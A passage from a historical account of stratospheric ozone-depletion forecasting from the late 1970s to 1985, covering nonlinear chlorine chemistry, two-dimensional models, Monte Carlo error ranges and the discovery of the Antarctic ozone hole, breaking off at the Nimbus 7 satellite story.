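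The balance also depended on every gas continuing to rise at the assumed rate. Scientists did not know why methane was increasing, so they could only extend the recent trend. When the Livermore modelers let the other gases rise and CFC emissions grow by 1.5 percent a year, the ozone column changed little for several decades. When CFC emissions grew by 3 percent a year, it shrank by 10 percent in 70 years and was still shrinking fast.

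### Chlorine and nitrogen

Until the early 1980s, most models showed a simple relationship in which each added part per billion of chlorine destroyed about the same percentage of the ozone column. Cicerone, Walters and Liu (1983), in *Nonlinear Response of Stratospheric Ozone Column to Chlorine Injections*, found that this no longer held in a one-dimensional model with up-to-date chemistry. They ran 14 versions of the model. Three of them show the pattern, given here as the percentage change in the ozone column compared with an atmosphere without CFCs:

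| Total chlorine (ppb) | Older, slower hydroxyl reactions | Newer rates, slow formation of chlorine nitrate | Newer rates, fast formation of chlorine nitrate |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 2.5 | −2.1 | −0.7 | +0.2 |
| about 5.4 | −7.5 | −3.0 | −0.7 |
| about 9 | −17.4 | −9.0 | −6.8 |

The older version used pre-1980 rates for the reactions of hydroxyl with nitric acid and peroxynitric acid, and its ozone losses were nearly proportional to the added chlorine. With the newer rates, the first few parts per billion of chlorine caused little ozone loss, and later additions caused much more. The two newer versions differed mainly in how fast chlorine nitrate forms. Laboratories had reported two values for this rate, one four times the other, and the rate panel considered both acceptable.

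The calculated reaction rates at 26 kilometers show how the first additions of chlorine could do almost no harm. In the version with fast chlorine nitrate formation, Cicerone and colleagues raised total chlorine from about 1.2 to 2.6 parts per billion. ClO then destroyed about 34,000 more ozone molecules per second in each cubic centimeter. But chlorine nitrate took up some of the nitrogen dioxide, so the nitrogen cycle destroyed 28,000 fewer. Ozone loss higher up also let through more ultraviolet light, which produced another 33,000 ozone molecules. After smaller changes in other reactions, the net result at this height was a gain in ozone.

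As chlorine rose from 7.5 to 9.4 parts per billion, ClO destroyed 167,000 more ozone molecules. There was now less nitrogen dioxide to capture ClO and more hydroxyl to free chlorine, so a growing share of the chlorine was active. The nitrogen cycle destroyed only 57,000 fewer ozone molecules and, with the other reactions counted, the extra ozone production was no longer enough to make up the difference.

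These numbers do not fully explain why the versions gave different results, because the older chemistry also produced a growing surplus of ozone at 26 kilometers. Cicerone and colleagues found the clearest difference in the supply of ozone mixing down from higher altitudes. With the older rates, this supply shrank at every height they examined as chlorine increased, but with the newer rates the amount passing 25 kilometers rose slightly before falling.

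If they were right, measurements of the ozone column would give little warning. A loss of 1 percent would not appear until after 2000, and the decline could then speed up greatly. If chlorine nitrate formed quickly, the column would grow slightly until about 2010. The UNEP committee had estimated that the world's ground stations could detect a change caused by human activity only if it reached 2 percent, or perhaps 4.

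None of the models in the 1985 comparison reproduced the nearly harmless first stage. For small additions of chlorine, they all gave ozone losses roughly proportional to the amount added. Two other modelers, Herman and McQuillan, had also failed to find such a stage and suggested that it depended on how a model averages day and night.

The steep losses at high chlorine were more robust. Prather, McElroy and Wofsy (1984), in *Reductions in ozone at high concentrations of stratospheric halogens*, calculated that the ozone column could shrink by more than 15 percent if chlorine became about as plentiful as reactive nitrogen (nitrogen oxides and their reservoirs). This could happen by the middle of the 21st century if emissions grew by 3 percent a year. Other modelers found similar behavior. Harold Schiff, who had led the Academy's 1979 panel, discussed the result in the same issue of Nature,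 in *Atmospheric chemistry: Ozone fears revisited* (1984).

The amount of nitrogen matters because chlorine nitrate can protect ozone only while there is enough nitrogen dioxide to bind much of the added ClO. As the amount of chlorine approaches that of nitrogen, there is no longer enough. Chlorine then becomes the main destroyer of ozone in the middle stratosphere, and chlorine nitrate does little to reduce the effect of further additions.

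Hydroxyl makes the change steeper. As chlorine nitrate ties up the nitrogen, less nitric and peroxynitric acid is left to remove hydroxyl. Hydroxyl therefore rises while nitric oxide falls, and both changes increase ClO.

In DuPont's model, the ozone loss from a given amount of chlorine depended heavily on the amount of reactive nitrogen. With 18 parts per billion of chlorine, the ozone column fell by 4.5 percent when there were 31 parts per billion of reactive nitrogen, and by 45 percent when there were 13. The groups in the 1985 comparison calculated different amounts of reactive nitrogen, which helps explain why they disagreed most at high chlorine. Doubling the added chlorine from 7 to 14 parts per billion raised the loss from 5.1 to 12.2 percent in the Livermore model, but from 2.9 to 17.8 percent in Harvard's.

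### Adding latitude

A single average column cannot show where on Earth the ozone disappears. The three two-dimensional models could, and they also gave a larger total. For CFC emissions at the 1980 rate, the global loss was about 9 percent: roughly 4 percent in the tropics, 9 percent at middle latitudes and 14 percent near the poles. (British scientists had just reported much larger losses over Antarctica.)

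The pattern comes from the slow circulation of the stratosphere. Air rises in the tropics, moves toward the poles and sinks there, mostly in winter. Near 40 kilometers, chlorine destroys much of the ozone at every latitude. In the tropics, strong ultraviolet light makes new ozone as low as 20 kilometers, which partly offsets the loss. At high latitudes, ozone-depleted air sinks into the lower stratosphere, where winter sunlight is too weak to replace the lost ozone. Most of the ozone column at those latitudes is in the lower stratosphere, so the column shrinks more than in the tropics.

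Methane adds to the contrast because it reacts with active chlorine to form hydrochloric acid. A satellite had measured about three times as much methane at 40 kilometers over the tropics as at 70 degrees latitude, so more of the chlorine near the poles stays active.

The contrast in ozone loss between high and low latitudes depends on how much air mixes sideways. The Mainz model mixed air strongly between latitudes, which brought tropical air with replenished ozone toward the poles. In winter its high latitudes lost nearly twice as much ozone as its low ones. The AER model mixed air much more weakly, and in February its high latitudes lost more than four times as much as its low ones. Measurements did not clearly favor either model. The AER model matched the observed methane better, but between 20 and 25 kilometers at 30°N it had only a third to an eighth of the reactive nitrogen that a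 satellite had detected. The Mainz model came closer to the satellite measurements. Johnston and colleagues judged that the treatment of air motion left the forecasts uncertain by about a factor of two.

**A test of proportionality.** Johnston and colleagues also checked whether the steep losses at high chlorine survived in two dimensions. They divided the percentage loss of ozone by the added chlorine to get a sensitivity, and then divided the sensitivity at high chlorine by the sensitivity at low chlorine. If ozone loss is proportional to chlorine, the ratio is 1. AER had run both kinds of model:

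| AER model | Added chlorine (ppb) | Ozone loss (%) | Sensitivity (% per ppb) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional | 7 | 4.6 | 0.66 | |
| One-dimensional | 14 | 15 | 1.07 | 1.63 |
| Two-dimensional | 6.9 | 8.5 | 1.23 | |
| Two-dimensional | 14.2 | 18 | 1.27 | 1.03 |

The two models are fairly close at the higher chlorine level but differ most at the lower one, where the one-dimensional model gives only about half as much loss as the other. Its milder forecast for moderate emissions came largely from treating the atmosphere as a single column.

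Transport explains most of the difference. The reactions that make the response nonlinear take place below about 30 kilometers, where chlorine nitrate forms readily. In a single-column model, ozone at those heights depends strongly on local reactions. In the two-dimensional model, winds carry ozone to high latitudes in about 100 days, but sunlight there would take longer to replace it. The amount of ozone there therefore depends mostly on what happened to the air before it arrived, and a change in local chemistry has little effect.

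The results at individual latitudes fit this explanation. The ratio was highest, about 1.1, in the subtropics, where sunlight makes ozone faster. Near the North Pole in spring it was 0.82, so each added part per billion of chlorine reduced ozone slightly less when chlorine was high than when it was low.

The AER two-dimensional model had too little nitrogen in the region that matters, which weakens the comparison. The Mainz models support the same conclusion, though less dramatically. In runs that also increased methane and nitrous oxide, their ratio was 1.27 in one dimension and 1.10 in two. The threshold did not disappear entirely. Two other modelers, Isaksen and Stordal, found that the response in their two-dimensional model was nearly proportional up to about 12 parts per billion of added chlorine but clearly nonlinear by 20.

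Adding latitude to the models also changed how the multi-gas forecasts could be interpreted. A two-dimensional study by the modeler Joanna Haigh, published in 1984, found column losses at high latitudes two or three times those in comparable one-dimensional models. The losses were about as large when carbon dioxide rose too. Johnston and colleagues suggested reading a small increase in a one-dimensional column as an increase in the tropics combined with a decrease at temperate and polar latitudes. The global average could therefore be near zero even if Europe and North America lost a substantial amount of ozone.

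### Chemistry, emissions and the loss near 40 kilometers

By 1985 a forecast could change because the chemistry was revised or because modelers assumed different emissions. Revised chemistry raised the Livermore figure from 4 percent to 7 percent in a year, with emissions held constant. The same model, with its chemistry unchanged, gave results ranging from a 12.4 percent loss to a 0.2 percent gain, depending on how much chlorine and which other gases the modelers assumed. Better laboratory work could reduce the uncertainty about chemistry, but emissions depended on industry, farming and the natural sources of methane and nitrous oxide.

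The Academy calculated its 2 to 4 percent loss for CFCs alone at constant emissions, but much of the public took it as a prediction of what would happen. Wuebbles told the Los Angeles Times that assuming emissions would stay at the 1980 rate was "silly", since production had grown by about 10 percent in each of the past three years. A 1985 report from the US Environmental Protection Agency forecast an ozone loss of 26 percent by 2075 if production grew by 2.5 percent a year, and as much as 60 percent by the middle of the 21st century if it grew by 4.5 percent. Many scientists thought these figures too high. Wuebbles calculated smaller losses, but they also increased with emissions.

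Johnston and colleagues expected the future amounts of methane, nitrous oxide and carbon dioxide to become the largest source of uncertainty within a few years. That would be true only if the models already contained the important reactions.

The predicted ozone loss near 40 kilometers depended much less on these choices, because chlorine's catalytic cycle is strongest at that height and winds matter little there. For CFC emissions at the 1980 rate, the assessment put the eventual loss there at 60 to 80 percent in all the models. The one-dimensional results ranged from 56 to 81 percent, and the largest losses at that height in the two-dimensional models were 50 to 60 percent. With about 8 parts per billion of chlorine, raising methane, nitrous oxide and carbon dioxide as well reduced the loss to between 35 and 55 percent, but no combination came close to eliminating it.

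This was therefore the best place to test the theory. The two-dimensional models calculated that chlorine should already have reduced ozone at 40 kilometers by at least 10 percent at all latitudes since about 1965, or somewhat less if methane and carbon dioxide had offset part of the loss. Measurements could not yet show whether it had. In 1983 UNEP described a study of 13 northern stations that found no statistically significant change between 32 and 48 kilometers. Volcanic dust disturbs these readings, and a second study that corrected for it found ozone falling by about 0.3 percent a year. The committee called that result preliminary because the study used dust measurements from a single station in Hawaii to correct the readings from all the others.

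## 1978 to 1985: the error bars, and what they left out

The Academy's 1976 forecast had a range of 2 to 20 percent, and most of that width came from a single factor of 2.5 for errors in the chemistry. The factor covered the laboratory errors in dozens of separate rate coefficients. In *Uncertainty propagation in a stratospheric model*, Stolarski, Butler and Rundel (1978) set out to calculate how those errors combine.

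### Two thousand runs of one model

They used Monte Carlo analysis, which means running a model many times with inputs drawn at random from their error ranges. Each run draws a new coefficient for every reaction and calculates the ozone loss. About two-thirds of the draws for each reaction fall within its reliability factor. The spread of the results shows how far the forecast could move if the true coefficients lie within their stated errors.

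A full model took too much computer time for this. In a companion paper, Rundel, Butler and Stolarski (1978) described a smaller model that solved directly for the steady state, held temperature fixed, and replaced the day-night cycle with approximate formulas. It gave ozone losses similar to those from larger models.

Stolarski and colleagues varied 55 rate coefficients in 2,000 runs and found that only about 10 of the coefficients made much difference. A preprint of the study, *Monte Carlo analysis of uncertainty propagation in a stratospheric model*, gives results for adding a small amount of chlorine, 1 part per billion, to a background of 1.5. The one-sigma range, which should contain the true value about two times in three, ran from the central estimate of ozone loss divided by 1.80 to that estimate multiplied by 1.69. The corresponding factors for the two-sigma range, with about 95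 percent confidence, were 3.23 and 2.86.

The published paper uses a larger addition of 5.7 parts per billion, closer to what steady emissions would eventually produce. For that addition, the one-sigma factors were 1.69 downward and 1.35 upward, and the two-sigma factors were 2.86 downward and 1.81 upward.

Another result from the same year suggested that errors in the coefficients were only part of the problem. In *The uncertainty in ozone calculations by a stratospheric photochemistry model*, Butler (1978) compared a one-dimensional model with measured stratospheric ozone, allowing for errors in the reaction rates, the sunlight and the boundary conditions. Even at the two-sigma limit of all these errors, the model could not match the measurements near 30 and 50 kilometers.

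Butler had left temperature and vertical mixing out of his test, so one of those might have been at fault. Otherwise the model lacked a process, or some laboratory errors were larger than chemists believed. A Monte Carlo analysis of such a model would still produce a precise-looking range for the ozone loss.

### The ranges of 1979

The National Research Council's 1979 report devoted two appendices to uncertainty. According to the European Commission's *Chlorofluorocarbons on the Environment* (1980), the Council's models gave an eventual ozone loss of 18.6 percent. The panel lowered this to 16.5 percent, mainly to allow for possible destruction of CFCs in the lower atmosphere and for their greenhouse effect. The panel's 95 percent range was 5 to 28 percent. NASA's assessment gave a most probable loss of 15 to 18 percent and a 95 percent range of 7.5 to 29.8 percent.

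The Academy's range is symmetrical, extending 11.5 percentage points either side of 16.5 percent, while NASA's runs from about half of 15 percent to about double it. Ehhalt, Chang and Butler argued for the symmetrical shape in *The probability distribution of the predicted cfm-induced ozone depletion* (1979). Many small independent errors added together tend to produce a bell curve, and their Monte Carlo calculation produced one. They put the standard deviation from rate coefficients alone at 29 percent of the predicted loss.

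The Academy combined the errors of 20 reactions and got a two-sigma factor of only 1.72. Johnston and colleagues later found that this was too small because the panel had ignored uncertainty about how the reaction rates change with temperature.

This omission matters because chemists measured many coefficients in a warm laboratory and extrapolated them to the cold stratosphere. A coefficient varies as exp(−B/T), so an error in B grows in importance as the temperature moves away from the one at which the measurement was made. If f is the error factor and ΔB the uncertainty in B, then

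f(T) = f(298) × exp[ΔB (1/T − 1/298)].

The 1985 ratings imply an uncertainty factor of 1.5 for the reaction of hydroxyl with peroxynitric acid at room temperature. At 230 kelvin, the factor is about 2.0 in one direction and 2.5 in the other.

British scientists writing for their government in 1979 raised a more basic objection, judging such estimates to be of "doubtful significance", as Jacobs reported. The European Commission compared the two sides and found that their calculations gave similar results, so it concluded that they disagreed about how far to trust the models. A one-dimensional model at the Harwell laboratory gave an ozone loss of 13 percent, and two-dimensional models at the Meteorological Office and Oxford gave 11 and 16 percent. But the Harwell result ranged from 6 to 22 percent depending on the assumed profile of vertical mixing. Two rival profiles had given the same loss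 in earlier tests, which evidently covered too few possibilities.

The British were right to distrust the American ranges. They stressed that one-dimensional models oversimplified the movement of air, but the forecast soon fell because of new hydroxyl chemistry. Their own two-dimensional models had given losses nearly as large as the American ones.

### How the ranges fared

Later forecasts can be used to test these ranges if they assume the same emissions, as those in the Livermore series do. The 1979 forecast in that series was a loss of 19 percent. The table applies each published error estimate to that figure to find the smallest loss forecasters should have expected at two sigma or 95 percent confidence.

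| Error estimate | Size of the downward error | Smallest loss, starting from 19% |
|---|---|---|
| Academy, 20 rate coefficients only | factor of 1.72 | 11.0 |
| NASA | factor of 2 | 9.5 |
| Ehhalt and colleagues | 58 percent | 8.0 |
| Stolarski and colleagues, 5.7 ppb chlorine | factor of 2.86 | 6.6 |
| Academy, full published range | factor of 3.3 | 5.8 |

Livermore's forecast was 5 percent in 1981, 4 percent in 1984 and 7 percent in 1985. The first two are below every limit in the table, and the third is within only the two widest ranges. All of these ranges failed within two years because they were based on the same mistaken understanding of the hydrogen reactions. One miss would have proved little, since a 95 percent range should fail one time in twenty.

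The Academy's cruder error estimate of 1976 did better. Its error factors for emissions, air movement and chemistry combine to about 2.9. Applying that factor to Livermore's 1977 forecast of 7 percent gives a range of 2.4 to 20 percent, which contains every later result through 1985. Between 1976 and 1979 the Academy's error factor for chemistry shrank from 2.5 to 1.72, while the forecast more than doubled.

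These comparisons use later forecasts rather than the true value, so they show only whether the ranges were wide enough to cover the changes that the next few years of laboratory work made to the forecasts.

The ranges failed because the uncertainties assigned to their inputs were too small. The industry's research panel wrote in the Chemical Manufacturers Association's *The Chlorofluorocarbon Ozone Theory* (1981) that several new rates lay "well outside the range of errors" in the Academy's report. The panel represented CFC producers, but the revised rates support its point. A reliability factor reflects the quality and agreement of existing measurements, which can all share the same error. Before 1977, the rate coefficient for HO2 + NO was forty times too small. Chemists would have had to assign that reaction a one-sigma factor of more than six for a two-sigma range to include the correct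 value.

Confidence in the forecast was high just before the 1980 revisions. At a meeting in November 1979, the United Nations committee on the ozone layer noted that scientists had looked for new reactions and gross errors in the rates but found none that seriously threatened the forecast. In UNEP's *Environmental Assessment of Ozone Layer Depletion and its Impact* (1980), the committee added that "the probability of their being discovered decreases with time". It expected an eventual loss of about 15 percent. Within a year, laboratories had reported the new hydroxyl rates, which cut the forecast by more than half.

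Cicerone was more cautious in *Perturbations of the Stratosphere and Ozone Depletion*, an appendix to the Academy's 1982 report. He wrote that it would not be surprising if the best estimates continued to oscillate. Nobody had yet positively detected chlorine nitrate, peroxynitric acid, hydrogen peroxide, hypochlorous acid or N2O5 in the stratosphere, although the calculated ozone losses depended on them.

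### Nine reactions

For the 1985 assessment, Johnston and colleagues worked out the effect of nine important reactions one at a time. They used the Livermore model with 15 parts per billion of chlorine, twice the methane and 20 percent more nitrous oxide. With the recommended coefficients, the ozone column shrank by 7.8 percent.

They first raised or lowered one coefficient by its one-sigma error and ran the model again. The sensitivity, r, is the fractional change in the ozone loss divided by the fractional change in the coefficient. For example, the reaction of hydroxyl with hydrochloric acid has an error factor of 1.32. Raising its coefficient by 32 percent increased the ozone loss by 18 percent, so r was 0.18/0.32, or 0.56. Lowering it by the same factor gave an r of 0.79, and the average was 0.68.

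If the ozone loss varies as a coefficient raised to the power r, an error factor f multiplies the loss by f to the power r, which equals exp(r ln f). Each reaction therefore contributes

u = r ln f.

The results for all nine follow. O* stands for an energized oxygen atom, and a minus sign means that a faster reaction reduces the ozone loss.

| Reaction | Sensitivity r | Error factor f | Contribution u |
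|---|---|---|---|
| ClO + O → Cl + O2 | +0.64 | 1.43 | +0.23 |
| Cl + CH4 → HCl + CH3 | −0.47 | 1.16 | −0.07 |
| OH + HCl → H2O + Cl | +0.68 | 1.32 | +0.19 |
| OH + HNO3 → H2O + NO3 | −0.53 | 1.30 | −0.14 |
| OH + HO2NO2 → H2O + O2 + NO2 | −0.25 | 2.20 | −0.20 |
| O* + M → O + M | +0.62 | 1.32 | +0.17 |
| O* + N2O → 2 NO | −1.26 | 1.30 | −0.33 |
| ClO + NO2 + M → ClONO2 + M | −0.34 | 1.56 | −0.15 |
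| O2 + sunlight → 2 O | −0.72 | 1.40 | −0.24 |

Independent errors partly cancel, so the contributions combine through their squares. The squares add up to 0.371, and the square root of that is 0.61. The combined one-sigma factor is

exp(0.61) = 1.84.

Dividing and multiplying 7.8 percent by the one-sigma factor of 1.84 gives a range of 4.2 to 14.4 percent. At two sigma the factor would be about 3.4, and the range roughly 2 to 26 percent. Johnston and colleagues pointed out that their one-sigma factor for nine reactions was larger than the Academy's two-sigma factor for twenty, even though the two studies gave nearly the same errors for the reactions they shared, apart from the temperature effect.

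The largest contribution comes from a reaction that doesn't involve chlorine, between an energized oxygen atom and nitrous oxide. It can produce either two molecules of NO or harmless N2 and O2. The error factor of 1.30 applies to the share that produces NO. Reducing that share by the one-sigma amount increased the ozone loss by nearly half, while raising it by the same amount cut the loss by only about 15 percent. The model contained so much chlorine that little reactive nitrogen was left to protect the ozone, which is probably why losing some nitrogen mattered more than gaining some.

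### The Monte Carlo runs of 1985

The nine-reaction method treats each error separately and assumes the effects multiply. Two Monte Carlo studies for the same assessment instead varied all the inputs together. The Livermore group could do only 100 pairs of runs, one of each pair with the added gases and one without. Halving the random error in a Monte Carlo result normally takes four times as many runs. The group therefore used Latin hypercube sampling, which divides each input's range into equally likely slices and draws once from every slice, so a small sample still covers the whole range.

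Two of the 100 pairs gave extremely large ozone changes, more than 3.5 standard deviations out. With a bell curve, this should happen about once in 2,000 runs. Both cases also had much less reactive nitrogen than instruments had measured, and the group discarded them. For the other 98, it reported these changes in ozone:

| Height | Change with recommended coefficients (%) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
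| Whole column | −7.7 | 5.8 |
| 20 km | +3.9 | 6.3 |
| 30 km | −11.2 | 10.0 |
| 40 km | −69.1 | 9.0 |

The one-sigma range for the column was a loss of 1.9 to 13.5 percent, close to the nine-reaction result. The standard deviation was three-quarters of the predicted loss for the column, but only about an eighth of it at 40 kilometers. Errors in the coefficients therefore had little effect on the forecast for the upper stratosphere.

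The second study, *Sensitivity of an atmospheric photochemistry model to chlorine perturbations* (Stolarski and Douglass, 1986), came from NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center and considered CFCs alone, at the emission rate of the time. With the recommended coefficients, the model gave an ozone loss of 5.0 percent. Over 329 cases with random inputs, the mean loss was 6.2 percent and the standard deviation 5.5, so the one-sigma range was 0.7 to 11.7 percent.

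The most common result was a loss of 2 to 3 percent, but a long tail of much larger losses pulled up the mean, so the results did not form the bell curve that Ehhalt and colleagues had argued for. The same study could therefore support a forecast of 2.5, 5 or 6 percent, depending on whether a reader used the most common result, the result with the best coefficients, or the mean.

At 3.5 times the emissions, the order reversed, and the recommended coefficients gave a larger ozone loss (40 percent) than the mean (31 percent, with a standard deviation of 17). The response to chlorine steepens sharply at high levels, but the level at which it steepens varies from case to case, so averaging probably smoothed it out.

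### Screening the runs against the atmosphere

Many of the 329 cases implied a present-day stratosphere unlike the real one. Stolarski and Douglass compared each case with measurements of NO, NO2 and ClO at 25 kilometers and kept only the cases that fell within the observed range for all three gases. This left 125 cases, with a mean ozone loss of 3.0 percent and a standard deviation of 2.2.

In *Uncertainty Calculations and Their Relationship to the Problem of Early Detection*, the two scientists explained which measurements ruled out which cases. Cases with large ozone losses tended to have too much ClO in the present-day lower stratosphere. Rejecting the cases with too much ClO removed nearly every forecast above 10 percent. The nitrogen measurements ruled out cases at both extremes, including some with small ozone losses and many that had already been rejected for their ClO.

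In the Monte Carlo runs, the amount of hydroxyl in the lower stratosphere was a poor predictor of the ozone loss. This was surprising, because Johnston and colleagues had traced the big swings since 1977 to hydroxyl and wanted it measured at 20 to 30 kilometers. Both findings can be true, because the swings came from a few large revisions to the hydrogen reactions, while the Monte Carlo runs also included errors in the chlorine and nitrogen reactions, which could hide the effect of hydroxyl.

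Screening used measurements of the atmosphere without breaking the rule that panels must never adjust a coefficient to fit them. It left every coefficient within its laboratory range and used the measurements only to select which combinations of coefficients to keep. Johnston and colleagues recommended screening as the standard tool for one-dimensional forecasts and hoped it would reduce the uncertainty from rate coefficients to a factor of two or less.

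In 1979, screening might well have revealed a problem, because the models overestimated ClO below 25 kilometers by more than a factor of ten. But several of the correct rates lay outside their stated ranges, so screening might have rejected nearly every case without showing which rate was wrong. It could equally have kept a few cases in which errors in two rates happened to offset each other.

A missing reaction is an even harder problem, because screening only selects among versions of the model that share the same reaction list. The Goddard runs showed evidence of some such fault. The model consistently had more ozone than the real stratosphere at 30 kilometers and generally had less at 40 and 50. None of the 300 or more cases came within the normal variability of the data at all three heights, so a strict test against ozone itself would have rejected them all.

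Stolarski and Douglass did not use ozone to screen the cases, because the 50 or so that fitted it best included both high and low forecasts, so the test would not have narrowed the range. But the mismatch was still evidence against the model as a whole. Butler had reported similar conflicts near 30 and 50 kilometers seven years earlier.

Where the measurements were taken also limited what they could show. In *Theory and Observations Model Simulations of the Period 1955-1985*, a later international review, Isaksen, Eckman and colleagues noted that the screening relied on data from middle latitudes and on a model without surface reactions. They accepted its main result, that combinations of coefficients more than twice as sensitive to chlorine as the recommended set fitted the atmosphere poorly. But a process confined to cold polar air could have a large effect there without showing up in ClO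 measured elsewhere.

### Why the ozone record could not decide

The most direct check would have been to see whether ozone was changing as predicted. The nuclear tests of 1961 and 1962 had seemed to offer such a check for nitrogen oxides, but Johnston had shown that natural variation in the record could hide a dip in ozone of about 4 percent.

Chang, Duewer and Wuebbles (1979), in *The atmospheric nuclear tests of the 1950's and 1960's*, calculated the tests' effect on ozone using several generations of chemistry. The chemistry used in the aircraft studies of the mid-1970s gave an ozone loss of 4 to 14 percent in 1963, too large to reconcile easily with the observations. More recent chemistry gave smaller losses, which fitted better.

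The comparison with the years of nuclear bomb tests seemed to favor the models of the late 1970s, in which nitrogen oxides destroyed little ozone. A year later, new rates for hydroxyl reactions made nitrogen oxides destructive in the models again. The better fit to the test years had therefore been weak support for the chemistry in the late-1970s models.

One reason is that nobody knew how much nitric oxide the bombs had made. Isaksen and colleagues give theoretical estimates of 0.4 to 1.5 × 10³² molecules per megaton. The eleven tests in their calculations had a combined yield of 247 megatons, which implies 0.5 to 1.9 million tonnes of nitric oxide. The height of the clouds was also uncertain, especially for the Soviet tests in the far north. A modeler could therefore change the calculated dip several-fold without changing the chemistry.

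Data from a single explosion were no more decisive. Christie's *Atmospheric ozone depletion by nuclear weapons testing* (1976) used satellite data from around the time of a small megaton-range test in the tropics and found less change in total ozone than the models of the day might have suggested. *The Effects of Nuclear War*, a 1979 study for the US Congress, concluded that past tests could not fully validate any chemistry model.

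For CFCs, scientists looked for a trend. The Chemical Manufacturers Association collected three analyses of ground-station records for 1970 to 1979, with two-sigma errors:

| Group | Change in total ozone over the decade (%) |
|---|---|
| University of Wisconsin | +0.8 ± 1.35 |
| Princeton University | +1.7 ± 2.0 |
| DuPont | +1.0 ± 1.2 |

All three ranges include zero, and none extends to a loss of 1 percent. The Academy's 1979 models, however, implied that CFCs had already destroyed 2.1 percent of the ozone, much of it presumably in the 1970s. The industry panel argued that a calculated loss to date of more than 1 percent would conflict with the measurements. By then its own calculation, using the new chemistry, gave a loss of 0.5 to 0.8 percent.

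This was reasonable evidence against the highest forecasts, but only if nothing else had been adding ozone. Cicerone described one possible source, the nitrogen oxides from ordinary jets, which help to make ozone near the jets' cruising height of about 10 kilometers. One group had calculated that growing air traffic could have raised ozone in the northern lower atmosphere by about 15 percent during the 1970s, enough to add 1.5 percent to the whole column. A loss of 1.5 percent in the stratosphere would then leave the total unchanged.

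Some natural changes in ozone were also unexplained. The European Commission reported that ozone over northern temperate latitudes had apparently fallen until 1962 and then risen to a peak in 1970, and that nobody knew the cause of the upward trend since 1963. The three statistical groups found that allowing for ozone's recovery from the bomb tests made no significant difference to their trends.

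Estimates of the smallest detectable change also varied. In 1979 the UNEP committee put it at 3 to 6 percent for a trend caused by human activity. In 1981 the industry panel put it at 1 to 2 percent, but two of the three groups behind that figure were estimating the threshold for a trend from any cause, which is easier to establish than one caused by people.

The industry panel called the records an "early warning system" and argued that governments could wait for either a better theory or a measured decline. But ozone would keep falling for years after emissions stopped, so a decline large enough to measure would still get worse. Scientists also could not use a near-zero trend to choose between a forecast of 5 percent eventual loss and one of 2 percent, because both implied very little change by 1980.

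### Reactions with no error range

Johnston and colleagues allowed for an uncertainty of about a factor of two from the rate coefficients, after screening, and another factor of two from air movement. The second figure was expert opinion, without a statistical basis. They thought nobody should be unduly surprised if a loss of 7 percent calculated in 1985 became 4 or 12 percent by 1988. They added that the effects of unrecognized chemicals and unknown reaction rates "cannot be quantified".

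The history of the forecasts gives a rough idea of what the error bars left out. From 14 percent in 1975 to 7 percent in 1985, the Livermore forecast typically changed by a factor of about 2.3 between one turning point and the next. This exceeds the one-sigma factor of 1.84 for the nine reactions, partly because the history includes discoveries such as chlorine nitrate as well as better measurements. Comparing only turning points exaggerates the typical revision, and although the calculation includes some surprises, it cannot put a limit on the size of the next one.

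Johnston and colleagues listed two groups of reactions that the models omitted but that might matter. The first involves sodium, which meteors leave in the high atmosphere. Sodium compounds drifting downward could react with hydrochloric acid to make sodium chloride, which sunlight splits, freeing the chlorine. If as little as 1 percent of the sodium reached 40 kilometers as molecules, it might release a significant amount of chlorine. Nobody had yet tried to measure these compounds there.

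The second group consists of heterogeneous reactions, which happen on or inside particles. The lower stratosphere always contains some droplets of sulfuric acid and water, and Johnston and colleagues thought several reactions might take place on them, including:

- ClONO2 + HCl → HNO3 + Cl2
- N2O5 + H2O → 2 HNO3
- HO2NO2 + H2O → HNO3 + H2O2

Chemists had found these reactions to be very slow between gases but fast on the walls of laboratory equipment. The first later proved central to the Antarctic ozone hole. It turns two chlorine reservoirs into chlorine gas, which sunlight quickly splits into free atoms. It also puts nitrogen into nitric acid, leaving less nitrogen dioxide to bind the chlorine again.

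No Monte Carlo run included this reaction, because nobody had measured its rate on such droplets. Johnston and colleagues called for laboratory experiments on such reactions before anyone tried to assess their effect on ozone.

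## 1985 to 1987: the Antarctic ozone hole and the missing surface reactions

In May 1985 Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that about a third of the ozone above Halley Bay, a station on the Antarctic coast at 76°S, was now disappearing every spring. Their paper, *Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction*, drew on nearly three decades of measurements from the station.

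Observers at Halley had measured ozone with a Dobson spectrophotometer since 1956. The instrument compares sunlight at two ultraviolet wavelengths, one that ozone absorbs appreciably and one that it barely absorbs. When there is less ozone overhead, more light at the first wavelength reaches the ground. The method works best with direct sunlight, so the observing season runs from the end of August to the middle of April, according to NERC, the British research council that archives the record.

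Rowland gives the average October column over Halley as about 310 Dobson units in the decade after 1957 and less than 200 in 1984, a drop of more than a third. Early-spring ozone there had always been lower than in the Arctic. Strong winter winds form a vortex around Antarctica that keeps out ozone-rich air from lower latitudes until about November. In the early years the column stayed level until that air arrived. By the 1980s it was still close to normal in late August but fell steeply during September. UKRI's *The story behind the discovery of the ozone hole* quotes Shanklin as thinking at first that the loss was "perhaps peculiar to Antarctica, and only of scientific interest".

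No forecast had predicted a loss this large. The atmospheric chemist Susan Solomon recalls in *Stratospheric Ozone Depletion: A Review of Concepts and History* (1999) that, before the discovery, scientists thought changes of a few percent in the ozone column might become observable sometime in the 21st century. The two-dimensional models in the 1985 assessment gave the largest polar losses, about 14 percent, but only at steady state, whereas ozone over Halley had already fallen by more than twice that much.

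Farman and colleagues criticized forecasting with one-dimensional models for 30°N, whose results were often "accepted by default as global estimates". They cited as examples two calculations from the previous two years, one by Cicerone, Walters and Liu and the other by Prather, McElroy and Wofsy. Both groups had studied how steeply ozone losses would rise as chlorine increased, but neither model represented the polar winter.

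The British scientists suspected chlorine because CFCs had increased as the ozone fell, while the winds in the lower stratosphere had apparently not changed. They suggested that extreme cold made the Antarctic stratosphere unusually sensitive to chlorine, mainly by altering the balance between NO2 and NO. They were right about chlorine, but other scientists had to work out the chemistry.

### The satellite readings

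NASA's Nimbus 7 satellite had carried ozone instruments since 1978. In *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?*, the climate scientist Gavin Schmidt (2017) uses accounts from members of the satellite team to correct the usual story that the satellite's software threw out the low Antarctic readings as errors and that nobody at NASA noticed until the British paper appeared.

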